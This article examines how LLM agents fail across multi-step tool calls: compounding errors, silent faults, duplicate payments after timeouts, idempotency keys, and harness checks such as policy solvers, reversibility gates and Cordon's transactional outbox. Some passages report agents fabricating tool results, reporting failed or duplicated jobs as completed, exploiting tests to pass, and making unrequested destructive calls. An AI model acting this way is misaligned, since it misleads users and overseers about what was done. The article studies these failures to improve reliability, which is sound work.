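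A time horizon is little help in predicting how reliably an agent will complete a long run of similar calls. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By that definition, settling a thousand invoices is a short task done many times. The chance of settling all of them correctly depends on how the agent's mistakes are spread across the invoices.

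### Does each step get harder in a longer job?

Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. The model receives a dictionary that assigns numbers to common words. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, Qwen3-32B, was getting the total right less than half the time within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation grew, so a constant p doesn't describe these models.

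To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with made-up ones and varied how many were wrong. Small models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when every earlier answer was right, which suggests that length alone was a problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters stayed nearly perfect with a correct history, but made more mistakes when the history contained more. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It may happen because models learn to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible continuation of a history full of errors.

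Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. At turn 100, Qwen3's reasoning models were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in their history were wrong or correct. Reasoning also let models complete much longer tasks in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432. Assuming each model's accuracy was the same at every step, it was about 99.99% per step for GPT-5 and 99.95% for Sonnet 4, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points made the feasible task five times as long.

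Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning may matter less for them than it did for earlier ones. But Zhao found another way in which length hurts, using reasoning models. Each task was a chain of small calculations in which every result fed into the next. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the same chain in two lengths, 24 steps and 48, and compared how often it got the first 24 steps right:

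- In the 24-step version, it did so in 697 of 800 runs (87%).
- In the 48-step version, it did so in 573 of 800 runs (72%), although these steps were identical.

A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the first 48 steps when the chain had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists added only 144 tokens, far fewer than a few tool replies add to an agent's history.

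Accuracy recovered when Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct 24th value and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The error rate was then about the same as in an ordinary 24-step task. Splitting a long job into shorter ones might therefore help an agent, if something checks the value passed from each part to the next. These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, so the size of the effect may be very different for a current agent.

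### How a wrong result travels

In the running-total task, an early mistake stays in the total even if the model makes every later addition correctly. Sinha and colleagues' measure of step accuracy counts those later additions as right because it scores each update only against the previous total. Errors carry through tool chains in the same way, so an agent can make 12 of its 13 calls correctly and still bill the wrong person.

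In the invoice job, at least three kinds of wrong value could get into the chain.

Suppose an agent searches for "J. Smith" and the service returns two customers. The agent takes the first, which is the wrong one, and uses that customer's identifier to look up the card, charge it and send the receipt. Every call is well formed and returns success, because the identifier belongs to a real customer.

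A value can become out of date between calls. Suppose an agent reads that invoice 1042 is for £240. Before it charges the customer, a colleague grants them a £50 credit, so the agent charges £240 for a debt of £190. Rechecking the earlier reply would not reveal the error, because the value was correct when the agent read it.

A tool can return a plausible but false reply. For example, an agent asks for all unpaid invoices, and a fault in the service cuts the list off after 50 of 80. The reply gives no sign that 30 are missing, so the agent deals with the 50 and reports that no invoices are outstanding.

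In each case the error happens in a read, or between a read and a write, and causes harm in a later write. A log of failed calls would be empty. *Beyond Fluency* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026), a position paper by Google engineers, proposes recording the first-error position, the step at which a run first departs from the truth. Knowing this step helps developers fix an agent, since the call that charges the wrong card may come several steps after the search that caused the error. The paper reports no measurements of its own.

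The damage from a mistake also depends on where it occurs. If one of 13 calls goes wrong, and each is equally likely to be the one, an average of six calls come after it. All six may be wrong too if every call uses earlier results, as with SafeActBench's refund numbers that must reappear in a later message, but none need be wrong if the calls are unrelated. The formula pⁿ counts both jobs as failures, regardless of how many calls are wrong.

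### Breaking tools on purpose

To see how agents cope with bad replies, researchers inject faults, which means that they make a working tool fail in a chosen way and watch what the agent does. *When Tools Fail* (2026) introduced ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step workflows in which later calls depend on earlier ones. A fault in ToolMaze is either explicit, with an error message, or silent, with a reply that looks normal but is wrong. It is also either temporary or permanent. The right response to a faulty read differs between the four combinations:

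| | Temporary fault | Permanent fault |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit error** | Try again | Use another tool, or report the problem |
| **Silent fault** | Notice that the reply is odd, then read again | Notice that the reply is odd, then check a different source |

Agents recovered from silent faults 37% less often than from explicit ones, which the study attributes to too much trust in corrupted replies. Workflows with more complicated dependencies caused a different problem, in which agents got stuck in loops of fruitless attempts. An agent that reads again after a permanent silent fault gets the same wrong value twice, which may make the value look confirmed. (Repeating a write is riskier, because the first attempt may have worked.)

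ToolMaze injects faults into individual tools. It leaves out cascades, where a silent error in one service causes errors in others, and *When Tools Fail* lists this as a limitation. ToolMaze's figures may therefore understate how hard it is to recover when several connected systems go wrong at once.

The harness can also introduce silent faults. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) found one in ToolMaze's software. Models sometimes wrote several calls in one reply, but the harness ran only the first. It kept the whole reply in the history, so the model later treated the skipped calls as having run. The study fixed the fault and repeated the affected runs. In such cases the harness, rather than a tool, gives the agent a false belief about the state, and a benchmark would count the resulting failure against the model.

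ReliabilityBench describes reliability as a surface R(k, ε, λ), where k is the number of repeated runs, ε is how much the test changes the request, and λ is how severely it disrupts the tools. To test the effect of ε, it rewords a request without changing its meaning and checks whether the agent still produces the same final state. Performance fell more steeply as tool faults increased than as requests changed.

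Simpler agents also held up better under stress. An agent that wrote critiques of its own failed attempts was less robust than one that only alternated between reasoning and tool calls. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) offers a partial explanation. When a tool fails silently, for example by returning a truncated result, the history contains no error for the agent to reflect on.

### When the agent reports success anyway

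*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* studies what agents report after a tool has failed. Its testbed makes real operating system calls and interferes with chosen ones, so the researchers know what the true result would have been. Agents sometimes invented a result even when they had received the tool's error message. False success can arise from this kind of fabrication or from an honest mistake, in which the agent accurately reports incorrect tool output. A stricter instruction to report errors could help with fabrication but not with honest mistakes.

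How often users meet false success depends on how often jobs fail as well as on how the agent reports them. Let P be the share of jobs that succeed and r the share of failed jobs that the agent reports as done. If it also reports every successful job as done, the share of "done" reports that are false is

(1 − P)r / (P + (1 − P)r)

Suppose r is one half. About 6% of reports of success are false when P is 88%, and about 32% are false when P is 51%. If accuracy per call fell from 99% to 95% on a 13-call job, a report of success would be five times as likely to be false, even if the agent reported its results in the same way.

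The value of r in this formula varies with the model and the kind of fault. AgentAbstain measured only a related kind of false report, in which an agent carried out an action and then claimed to have refused. Sinha, Das and their co-authors suspect that training models to be helpful makes false reports more likely, because a fluent account of a finished job keeps the conversation going better than an error does.

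An outside checker can catch some false reports, but what it catches depends on what it looks at:

| What happened | Checker reads only the final answer | Checker compares only the final state |
|---|---|---|
| The bank declined the card, and the agent reported the invoice as settled | Misses it | Catches it, if it runs after the bank's decision |
| The agent deleted a file and then recreated it | Misses it | Misses it |
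| The agent emailed the wrong customer first | Misses it | Catches it only if the comparison includes sent mail |
| The agent charged the right amount without checking it | Misses it | Misses it |

Benchmarks typically compare final states, but an agent can reach the right final state after breaking a constraint or making an unrequested destructive call, as the World of Workflows and CAREFUL-Bench results showed. METR finds a similar problem with software tasks, where agents score substantially lower when people judge the work as a whole than when an automatic test does. Its staff also review suspicious runs for agents that passed the test by exploiting it.

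Checking every call would catch the deleted file and the misdirected email. It wouldn't necessarily catch the false list of unpaid invoices, because the call was correct and only the reply was wrong. To catch that, the checker needs a source that the fault hasn't affected, such as the accounting system's database. It also needs to check at the right time, because querying the payment service while a charge is still queued returns the same "accepted" status that the agent received.

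## What can an agent do when it cannot tell whether a call took effect?

When a charge is queued, the agent at least gets a reply. Suppose instead that the agent charges the customer's card £240 for invoice 1042 and the call times out after 30 seconds without a reply. The request may have failed on its way to the payment service. The service may have taken the money, but its reply was lost. Or the request may still be on its way, and the service will take the money later.

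When a request to charge a card times out, the agent can't tell whether the charge failed, went through, or is about to go through. It should retry only if the charge failed. An error from the server may be no clearer. *Advanced error handling*, a developer guide from the payment company Stripe, advises treating a request that returned error 500 (a server-side fault) as "indeterminate", because it may have had effects anyway.

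The obvious response is a read-back, which means reading the data after a write to check whether the write took effect. If the agent looks up the customer's payments and finds the £240, it knows that only the reply got lost. If it finds nothing, the request may have failed or may still be in progress.

### A charge that lands 90 seconds late

Suppose the first request gets stuck and reaches the payment service after 90 seconds:

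| Time | What happens | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the £240 charge | Nothing yet |
| 30 s | The agent's waiting time runs out | A timeout |
| 35 s | The agent looks up the customer's payments | No payment for invoice 1042 |
| 40 s | The agent sends the charge again, and the service takes £240 | Success |
| 90 s | The first request arrives, and the service takes another £240 | Nothing, unless it looks again |

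The agent checked before it retried, but the customer still paid £480. Checking at the 120-second mark instead would have prevented this, but the agent had no way to tell that 120 seconds was long enough.

An agent has to wait longer before checking if new records are slow to appear. Suppose new payments take two minutes to show up in a service's search results, as its documentation says. If a charge request times out at 30 seconds, a careful agent might wait two minutes and search at 150 seconds. But if the charge went through at 90 seconds, it appears only at 210, so the agent finds nothing and charges the card again. The agent should have counted the two minutes from when the charge went through, but it couldn't observe that moment.

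### Why checking is not enough, and why keys are

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proved two results about this problem. "Exactly once" means that each required effect happens and none happens twice.

The first result concerns a write that adds another effect each time it runs, on a service with no protection against repeats. Let t₀ be the time of the timeout and λ the lag before an effect shows up in reads. Compare a world in which the original request never runs with one in which it runs at t₀ + δ. If an agent always completes the task within a time T in the first world, it always causes a duplicate in the second whenever δ > T + λ. The proof goes like this:

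1. If the original request never runs, the task gets done only if the agent sends the write again. An agent that always finishes must therefore do so by t₀ + T.
2. If the original is merely late, every read gives the same answer as if it had never run, until it takes effect and becomes visible.
3. The agent has only these answers to go on, so it sends the write again in this world too.
4. The original then also takes effect, which makes two.

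The condition is stricter than the proof requires. Any δ above T is enough, because a lag only delays when the original call becomes visible. In the timeline, the agent retried 10 seconds after the timeout, and the original call took effect 60 seconds after the timeout.

This result holds however well the agent reasons. The agent can report the charge as uncertain or ask someone, rather than insist on finishing the task. Or, if the service guarantees that no request stays in flight longer than Δ, it can wait until t₀ + Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

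The second result uses an idempotency key, an identifier sent with a write so that the service carries it out at most once. Suppose the service returns the original result when it receives the same key again, and resumes an interrupted batch where it stopped. If an agent keeps sending the write with the same key until the service acknowledges it, the write takes effect exactly once. The key prevents the service from repeating the write, and the acknowledgement confirms that the service carried it out.

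| What happened to the first request | What the repeat does |
|---|---|
| It never ran | Takes effect |
| It ran, but the reply got lost | Returns the original result |
| It is still in flight | Takes effect, and the late original then changes nothing |
| It ran partly, as in a batch of records | Completes the rest |
| The network delivered it twice | Returns the original result, since the second copy changed nothing |

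If both charge requests carry the same key, the agent can retry without finding out which of the three cases it is in. In the timeline, the customer pays £240 at 40 seconds. When the first request arrives at 90 seconds, the service has already processed a charge with that key, so it takes no more money.

### Testing agents with faults

Li built a benchmark called LIMBO to measure what agents do in these situations. It simulates six services: social media, billing, support tickets, email, a database and software deployment. A minority of writes accept an idempotency key. Some reads are always up to date, while others lag by two or three minutes. One social network has no way to list posts.

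The tasks come from twelve templates, such as billing several customers and then notifying the finance team, and each task ends with an instruction to perform every action exactly once. LIMBO attaches a fault to one chosen write. Its twelve fault modes include timeouts and server errors, some of which hide a write that took effect, as well as requests that take effect late, batches that stop halfway, and requests that the network delivers twice. LIMBO also has plainly worded failures, such as a rate limit, in which the write had no effect.

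In LIMBO, an agent can wait on a simulated clock or ask a simulated operator, who looks up what happened and answers after 15 simulated minutes. At the end, the agent reports a status and lists any operations it is unsure about. LIMBO grades the run against a ledger of everything that took effect, so a double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it.

Li ran nine models in a minimal harness, and tried some of them in three production harnesses as well: Codex CLI, GitHub Copilot CLI and Hermes. The experiments came to 25,930 runs in all. The table gives the share of runs with a duplicate in the minimal harness, and in the last column the share of all runs with a fault in which the agent did everything exactly once:

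| Model | Lost reply, misleading error or partial batch | Request still in flight | Request delivered twice | Exactly once, all faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 25% | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 0% | 46% | 74% | 77% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 65% | 74% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 68% | 74% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14% | 59% | 74% | 69% |
| Grok 4.7 | 11% | 72% | 75% | 71% |
| MAI-Code 1.1 Flash | 43% | 70% | 75% | 63% |
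| GPT-5.4 mini | 21% | 71% | 75% | 71% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 84% | 85% | 51% |

When a timeout hid a write that had gone through, the first six models, which Li classes as frontier models, duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. They nearly always checked before retrying. After a misleading server error, the figure was 8%. MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 mini duplicated the write in 18% of runs after a timeout and 47% after a misleading error. (GPT-4.1 completed only part of the tests, so Li leaves it out of the combined figures.)

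When the request was still in flight, the same six models duplicated it in 56% of runs. In one run, Opus 5.5 had to announce a software release on LinkedIn. When its post timed out, it listed the recent posts, did not find it and posted again. It then finished the task and reported success, and the original post appeared at 90 seconds. After the same fault, GPT-6 Astra published on another network before checking LinkedIn, then asked the operator instead of posting again.

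All 123 agents that waited at least a minute and then retried caused a duplicate, nearly always because they counted the documented lag from the error, as described earlier. This doesn't show that waiting is useless, because the count excludes agents that waited, found the effect and stopped.

The 74% rate for requests delivered twice mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's writes have no protection against repeats, so we can learn little about the models from it. The agent sees an ordinary success message, and only a key sent with the first attempt could have helped. Eight of the nine models therefore have almost the same rate.

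Li also estimated how much of the explained variation in duplicates came from the model and from the tool's contract, which here means whether the write accepts a key and how well a read can confirm it. The model accounted for 53% and the contract for 30% when a read-back could settle what had happened, compared with 8% and 81% when it couldn't. The harness made almost no difference in either case, with duplicate rates ranging only from 26% to 30% across the minimal harness and the three production ones.

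### How much do the instructions and the read path matter?

The 0.5% figure depends partly on the instruction to act exactly once. Li removed that instruction for six models and repeated the runs. When a read-back could show whether the call had taken effect, duplicates rose from 4% to 7% among the frontier models and from 29% to 51% among the weaker ones. When the request was still in flight, the overall duplicate rate rose from 58% to 71%. Users seldom include such an instruction, so the main results probably make agents look slightly more reliable than they are in practice.

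An unreliable way to check writes can be worse than none. Agents duplicated 28% of writes when they could check an up-to-date record and 31% when the record lagged, but only 13% when they could not check at all. When they could not check, the frontier models asked the operator 87% of the time, and the operator always answered truthfully. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 13% figure comes from the only social network where agents could not check. It still fits what happened on LinkedIn, where Opus 5.5 had an empty list to rely on and didn't ask anyone.

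Agents showed no sign of the extra caution that irreversible writes deserve. After an ambiguous fault, they repeated an irreversible write (an email or a comment) without checking in 9.6% of runs and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference could be due to chance.

### What keys achieve and what waiting costs

To test keys directly, Li made one change to the services, which was to let every write that isn't naturally idempotent accept a key, and noted this in the tool descriptions. Agents attached a key in 98% of the runs with a fault, without being told to. Across the four models in this experiment, duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. They fell from 61% to 9% for late requests and from 74% to 7% for requests delivered twice.

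The remaining duplicates occurred because the agent used keys inconsistently. Li examined retries of late requests and found no duplicates among the 432 in which the agent reused the original key. In 56 others, the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these produced a duplicate. In two more, the agent changed the key for the retry, for example by appending "-retry1", and the service treated the retry as a new request. A harness could prevent this by choosing one key for each intended action and using it whether or not the model writes its own.

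Waiting can also work if the delay is short and known. Li added software that holds back a repeated write for a set time, checks whether the original has taken effect, and only then lets the repeat through. The table compares how this method and keys handle late requests. The delay was always 90 seconds in one test and ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours in the other.

| Strategy | 90 s delay: exactly once | Minutes per run | Varied delay: exactly once | Minutes per run |
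|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides by itself | 39% | 2.9 | 34% | 2.8 |
| Wait 2 minutes, then check | 99% | 3.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 99% | 6.2 | 67% | 6.1 |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | not tested | not tested | 84% | 49.9 |
| Keys on every write | 91% | 0.9 | 92% | 0.9 |

Waiting two minutes did better than keys as agents actually used them when the delay was fixed. When delays varied, even waiting an hour did worse than the keys, and it made the average run more than fifty times as long. A system that could see requests in flight and wait exactly as long as necessary would still have needed 19.5 minutes per run.

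### When software retries or checks for the agent

Many programs that connect to online services retry failed requests automatically. When Li added up to three automatic retries after timeouts and server errors, exactly-once success fell from 72% to 50%. The software repeated the write before any error reached the models, so their usual check before retrying no longer helped.

Automatic retries are much safer with idempotency keys. Stripe's software kits can generate a key and reuse it for each automatic retry, but only within a single call to the kit. If the agent sees a timeout and writes the charge again, it makes a separate call. For this situation, Stripe advises developers to store the key themselves and send it with every attempt. A developer who turns Stripe's service into a tool for an agent has to do this, because the model may never see the key.

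Software can also do this check for the agent. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tested a wrapper that looks for the intended effect after an ambiguous error and retries the call only if the effect is missing. The tests used one small Gemini model on two simulated tasks. At the highest fault level, the wrapper reduced the share of runs with duplicates from 72% to 20% on one task and from 76% to 20% on the other.

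But the comparison agent was prompted to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys, so the results reflect the harm from those instructions more than the benefit of the wrapper. When Li tried a similar wrapper on agents that could decide for themselves, duplicates fell from 40% to 35% for MAI-Code 1.1 Flash and rose slightly, from 20% to 22%, for GPT-6 Sol. Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues acknowledge that their wrapper can't prevent failures when the check reads outdated records.

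Even a good model can become less careful when told that its retries will be checked. Li tested a fuller safety layer that told the model that any identical retry would be verified. Adding it cut the share of runs in which GPT-6 Sol asked the operator about late requests from 12% to 3%. The model's duplicate rate on these requests rose from 50% to 71%, because the layer couldn't detect requests still in flight either.

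### What the user hears

In the main experiment, 1,279 runs produced a duplicate. Agents reported 90% of these runs as completed, and in 80% they also listed no operation as uncertain, so the user would have had no reason to look for a second charge.

Many of these reports must have been honest, because an agent whose request arrived twice received only success responses. The reports are harder to excuse when a call had timed out. Opus 5.5 received a timeout on its first LinkedIn post, so it could have listed that post as uncertain. A user told "the first attempt timed out, so please check for a second post" can delete any duplicate in a few seconds.

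### Callable and operable tools

Wang (2026), in *Callability Is Not Operability*, calls a tool callable if an agent can find it and write a valid call, and operable if its interface also gives the agent what it needs to continue safely when something goes wrong. By this standard, `charge_customer` is callable with a correct schema, but it is hardly operable without an idempotency key or a dependable way to look up a charge.

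Wang gives a formal condition for when an interface leaves an agent stuck. Let h and h′ be two possible histories, such as "the charge went through" and "the charge failed". Let Γ(h) be what the agent can observe after h, and A(h) the set of next steps that would be safe after h. The interface is ambiguous when

Γ(h) = Γ(h′) and A(h) ∩ A(h′) = ∅.

The problem arises when an agent cannot tell whether a call took effect and no single next step is safe in both cases. An interface can solve this problem by removing either condition. A reliable status lookup lets the agent tell the two cases apart. An idempotency key does not, but it makes sending the call again safe in both.

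The condition rarely holds literally, because reading a record or asking a person is usually safe whether or not the call took effect. It best describes cases where the agent has no such steps left and must either act or give up.

Wang's benchmark, AFT-Bench, compares interfaces while keeping everything else the same. In each pair of runs, the task, the underlying service, the starting state, the fault and the model are identical, and only the interface differs. Wang first tested the features with a fixed program in place of a model, then froze the design and ran Qwen 3.7 Plus, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol on six kinds of task. The combined results were:

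| What the better interface adds | Situation | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| A search for tools instead of the full list | 10 to 1,000 tools available | About 4,013 fewer tokens, with no loss in finding the right tool |
| A way to resume a call | Temporary interruption | Recovery up 100 points |
| A lasting record of each call's progress | The running program loses its memory | Recovery up 100 points |
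| Protection against repeated effects | Reply lost after the effect | Duplicates down 56.9 points |
| Conditions checked at the moment of writing | Outdated data or withdrawn permission | Unsafe writes down 50 points |
| A check of the final state | False report of success or failure | Wrong final claims down 27.8 points |

The two 100-point gains follow almost directly from the design, because Wang removed the ability to resume a call and then caused interruptions that only resuming could repair. The gains show that no model found a way around the missing feature, but their size means little.

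The other gains depend more on the model. Checking the final state added 27.8 points on average, but the gain was 35 points for Qwen, 48 for DeepSeek and zero for GPT-5.6 Sol, which already worded its final reports cautiously enough to avoid these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol also gained less than the others from protection against duplicates, which fits its results in LIMBO, where it almost never duplicated a write whose reply was lost.

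Wang repeated the safety tests with a real SQLite database instead of the simulated one. The weaker interfaces produced nine duplicate effects and three unsafe writes, and the better ones produced neither.

### How close are simulated faults to real services?

Real services have these faults. According to Stripe's guide, a lost connection leaves the outcome unknown, and a 500 error may be returned even though the operation completed. But neither benchmark measures how often this happens. LIMBO puts a fault into nearly every run, and Wang describes the effects in AFT-Bench as conditional on the failure occurring. If one charge in 10,000 timed out while still in flight, an agent that duplicated half of those would charge about one customer in 20,000 twice. Nobody seems to have published how often these faults occur in agents' real calls. LIMBO's long delays are also Li's modelling choice, and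 it may be very rare for a payment request to arrive two hours late.

Support for keys varies more among real services than in LIMBO. In LIMBO's ordinary version, only two of the eleven kinds of write that need a key accept one, and Li suspects that many real services do worse. In the first version of its interface, however, Stripe accepts keys on every request that creates or updates something. Shopify's *Idempotent requests* lists a narrower set, including card payments and subscription billing. It also warns that some updates that look safe to repeat need a key because they trigger other operations that are unsafe to repeat. `mark_invoice_paid` would need one if each repeat emailed the customer another receipt.

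In practice, keys also expire, whereas Li's second result assumes that the service keeps every key indefinitely. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the company may remove a key once it is 24 hours old, and reusing a removed key creates a new request. Chargebee's *Idempotent requests* gives a window of only 30 minutes. Under LIMBO's varied delays, roughly a quarter of late requests would arrive after a 30-minute window had closed, and the customer could pay twice even though the agent had used its key correctly.

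It also assumes that an acknowledgement eventually comes. In the first version of Stripe's interface, if the original request ended in a 500 error, every retry with the same key returns that stored error, so an agent that retries until it sees a success would never stop. The second version instead tries to complete the failed work and keeps keys for 30 days.

MCP has no standard argument for an idempotency key, and its latest revision makes such a key more useful. Since July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol, a harness that loses its connection during a call also loses the reply and has to send the call again as a new request with a new identifier. So the service can't use that identifier to recognise a repeat. Under the proposal behind the change, also by Model Context Protocol, servers treat the lost connection as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical, but a charge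 may already have gone through by then.

For work that must survive a lost connection, the proposal suggests using tasks, an MCP feature in which the server returns a handle that the harness can use to fetch the result later. If the connection breaks before the handle arrives, the agent still can't tell whether the work has begun, and the July revision also removed the method for listing tasks.

When an agent has no other way to tell whether a call took effect, someone has to investigate. If a charge is still unresolved after 24 hours, Stripe advises against retrying with either the old idempotency key or a new one. It recommends that the developer look for the payment, inspect the request in Stripe's dashboard and, if that fails, contact support before charging the customer again.

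## Can the software around an agent contain a wrong call?

Even a careful agent makes some wrong calls, so developers also try to limit the damage through the harness, which can block a bad call before it runs.

### Checking a call against written rules

Companies usually put their rules in the agent's prompt, where the model may overlook or misapply them. Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, moved the check into the harness. They translated an airline's policy into logical constraints for Z3, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. A check works like this:

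1. The agent writes a call, for example to cancel a booking.
2. A language model reads the conversation and the call's arguments, and fills in the facts that this tool's rules depend on, such as when the customer booked.
3. The harness gives Z3 the policy, these facts and the statement that the policy permits the cancellation.
4. If all the statements can be true together, the call runs. If they contradict each other, the harness blocks the call and shows the agent which statements conflict. The agent can revise its plan up to three times.

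On the 50 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the checker reduced the share of GPT-4.1's writes that were invalid from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct writes, and its overall success rate hardly changed. But it became more consistent. With the checker, its chance of succeeding four times in a row was 26% lower than its chance of succeeding once, compared with 40% lower without the checker.

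Z3's logic is dependable, but a language model supplies the facts, and people have to get the rules right. The first automatic translations of the policy contained errors that stopped them from running, or left out many rules. A commercial tool produced a much fuller version, which included the rule that customers may cancel within 24 hours of booking, but not the rule that later cancellations need another valid reason. A human reader would assume the second rule from the first, but Z3 applies only the rules it is given, so it let forbidden cancellations through. Winston and colleagues fixed such gaps by hand, partly by running the benchmark and repairing what went wrong, so the checker might do worse on tasks they hadn't seen.

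### Blocking calls that are hard to reverse

A call can obey every rule and still be a mistake, so another approach is to block calls that would be hard to undo. In POLAR, from Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, a person first records how to reverse each tool that writes:

| Tier | How to reverse the call | Score |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool exactly reverses it | w |
| T2 | It is reversible while some condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
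| T3 | Another tool compensates for it at a loss | w × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | Impossible, because the call uses something up | 0 |
| T5 | Impossible, because the effect reaches the outside world | 0 |

Here w is the person's confidence in the entry, from 0 to 1. Before a write, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls π that would undo it, and scores the sequence by its weakest step u:

φ(π) = min φ(u)

The software blocks the write if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. Suppose the entry for `charge_customer` lists a refund as the way to reverse the charge, with a confidence of 0.95 and a loss of 0.1. The charge then scores 0.95 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.855, so the software allows it. Emailing a receipt scores 0, so the agent could never send one.

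Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three kinds of customer service in τ²-bench. It raised the average task score, measured from 0 to 1, in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and service. The four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on airline tasks. In retail, gpt-oss-120B's score fell from 0.46 to 0.21. The calls that POLAR blocked most often there were returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are entitled to request.

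Even the airline gains may have little to do with reversibility. When Kang and colleagues removed entries so that POLAR blocked nearly every write, one of the weaker models gained 0.087 points, slightly more than the 0.080 it gained with all the entries. Presumably this model's writes were wrong so often that it scored better without them.

### Checking the calls with the largest expected loss

Difficulty of reversal is only one reason to examine a call, and checking takes time and attention. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, propose allocating checks according to the expected loss, p × c, where p is the probability that the call is wrong and c is the harm if it is, from 0 to 1. For each option m, such as running the call directly or asking a person, the harness calculates

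J(m) = γₘ · p · c + λ · k(m) + μ · q(m)

and chooses the option with the lowest total. γₘ is the share of mistakes that the option fails to catch, k(m) is its computing cost and q(m) is the cost of interrupting someone. λ and μ set how much these costs matter.

Take two calls that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. With the standard values in the study, the costs are roughly:

| Option | A search (c = 0.05) | An irreversible payment (c = 0.8) |
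|---|---|---|
| Run it directly | **0.01** | 0.16 |
| Verify it automatically first | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Ask a person to approve it | not available | **0.06** |

The search runs directly and the payment goes to a person. A harness that considered only uncertainty would treat them the same.

Zhang and colleagues compared rules for checking calls in a simulation of jobs with 20 calls each. Ranking calls by uncertainty left 14.8% of jobs with a seriously harmful mistake, while CASEL left 7.0% with the same amount of computing. A simpler rule, which gave the strongest available check to the calls with the highest p × c, left 5.8%, but it sent 12.6% of calls to a person, compared with 8.7% for CASEL. Adding a limit on the total risk of each job raised CASEL's rate of seriously harmful mistakes to 11.8% of jobs, because once a job reached the limit, its remaining checks went to low-risk calls.

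The simulation used no real agents, and its results depend on assumptions about how well each check works. It assumes that people catch 96% of the mistakes in the calls they review, which is optimistic if they approve dozens of requests a day. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every check, CASEL still did slightly better than ranking by uncertainty, leaving 21% of jobs with serious harm compared with 24%.

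### Transactions and sagas

Calls that are acceptable individually can be wrong in combination. In an example from Trofimov and Novikov, an agent has 1,500 euros to book a trip. To save time, it books a 900 euro flight and a 700 euro hotel in parallel. Both calls succeed, but the total is 1,600 euros, so the agent has to abandon the trip. It cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

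Databases avoid this kind of half-finished result with transactions. A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. If a bank moves £240 between two accounts in one transaction, a crash halfway through can't leave the money missing from both. Committing a transaction makes its changes permanent, and aborting it discards them. The usual requirements have the acronym ACID:

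- **Atomicity:** either all the changes happen or none do.
- **Consistency:** the data still obey the database's rules afterwards.
- **Isolation:** transactions that run at the same time don't interfere with each other.
- **Durability:** committed changes survive a crash.

A single database can provide all this because it controls the data and can hide unfinished changes. An airline and a hotel have separate systems, and neither will normally hold its booking open until the other is ready. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas in 1987 for long jobs like this. A saga divides the job into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairs each step with a compensation. If a step fails, the software runs the compensations for the earlier steps in reverse order. For example, if a train booking fails after the flight and hotel bookings have succeeded, the software cancels the hotel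 and then the flight.

Sagas give up isolation, so other people can see and act on each step before the job is finished. They also need a working compensation for every step.

*GoEX* (2024) proposed a similar approach for agents, in which the agent acts and the user then checks the result. It offers a way to undo calls and tries to limit the damage from those that can't be undone. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) then applied sagas to teams of agents. Models can forget details in long conversations, so SagaLLM separately stores what a cancellation would require, including confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and which bookings depend on which. If a flight booking fails, it can then find the hotel and train bookings to cancel. Chang and Geng tested it on planning problems, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner, so their results provide little evidence of how well compensation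 works with real services.

### Cordon: holding effects until the task is done

Compensation can't recall an email. Cordon, a system from Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, therefore treats the whole task as one transaction and delays its effects:

1. **Prepare.** The harness applies changes to files in a separate copy of the workspace, which the agent can read. Emails and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox. The harness also records which earlier results each new result came from.
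2. **Validate.** Before anything leaves the copy or the outbox, the harness checks all the pending changes together against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the company's policy.
3. **Commit or abort.** If the changes pass, the harness moves the files into the real workspace and sends the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

Suppose an agent investigating a system failure reads logs that contain a secret key, then posts a summary of them to a chat channel. Reading logs and posting updates are both normal, so checking each call separately would probably allow both. Cordon records that the message derives from text containing a secret, so the harness can block it even if the summary has reworded the secret beyond recognition.

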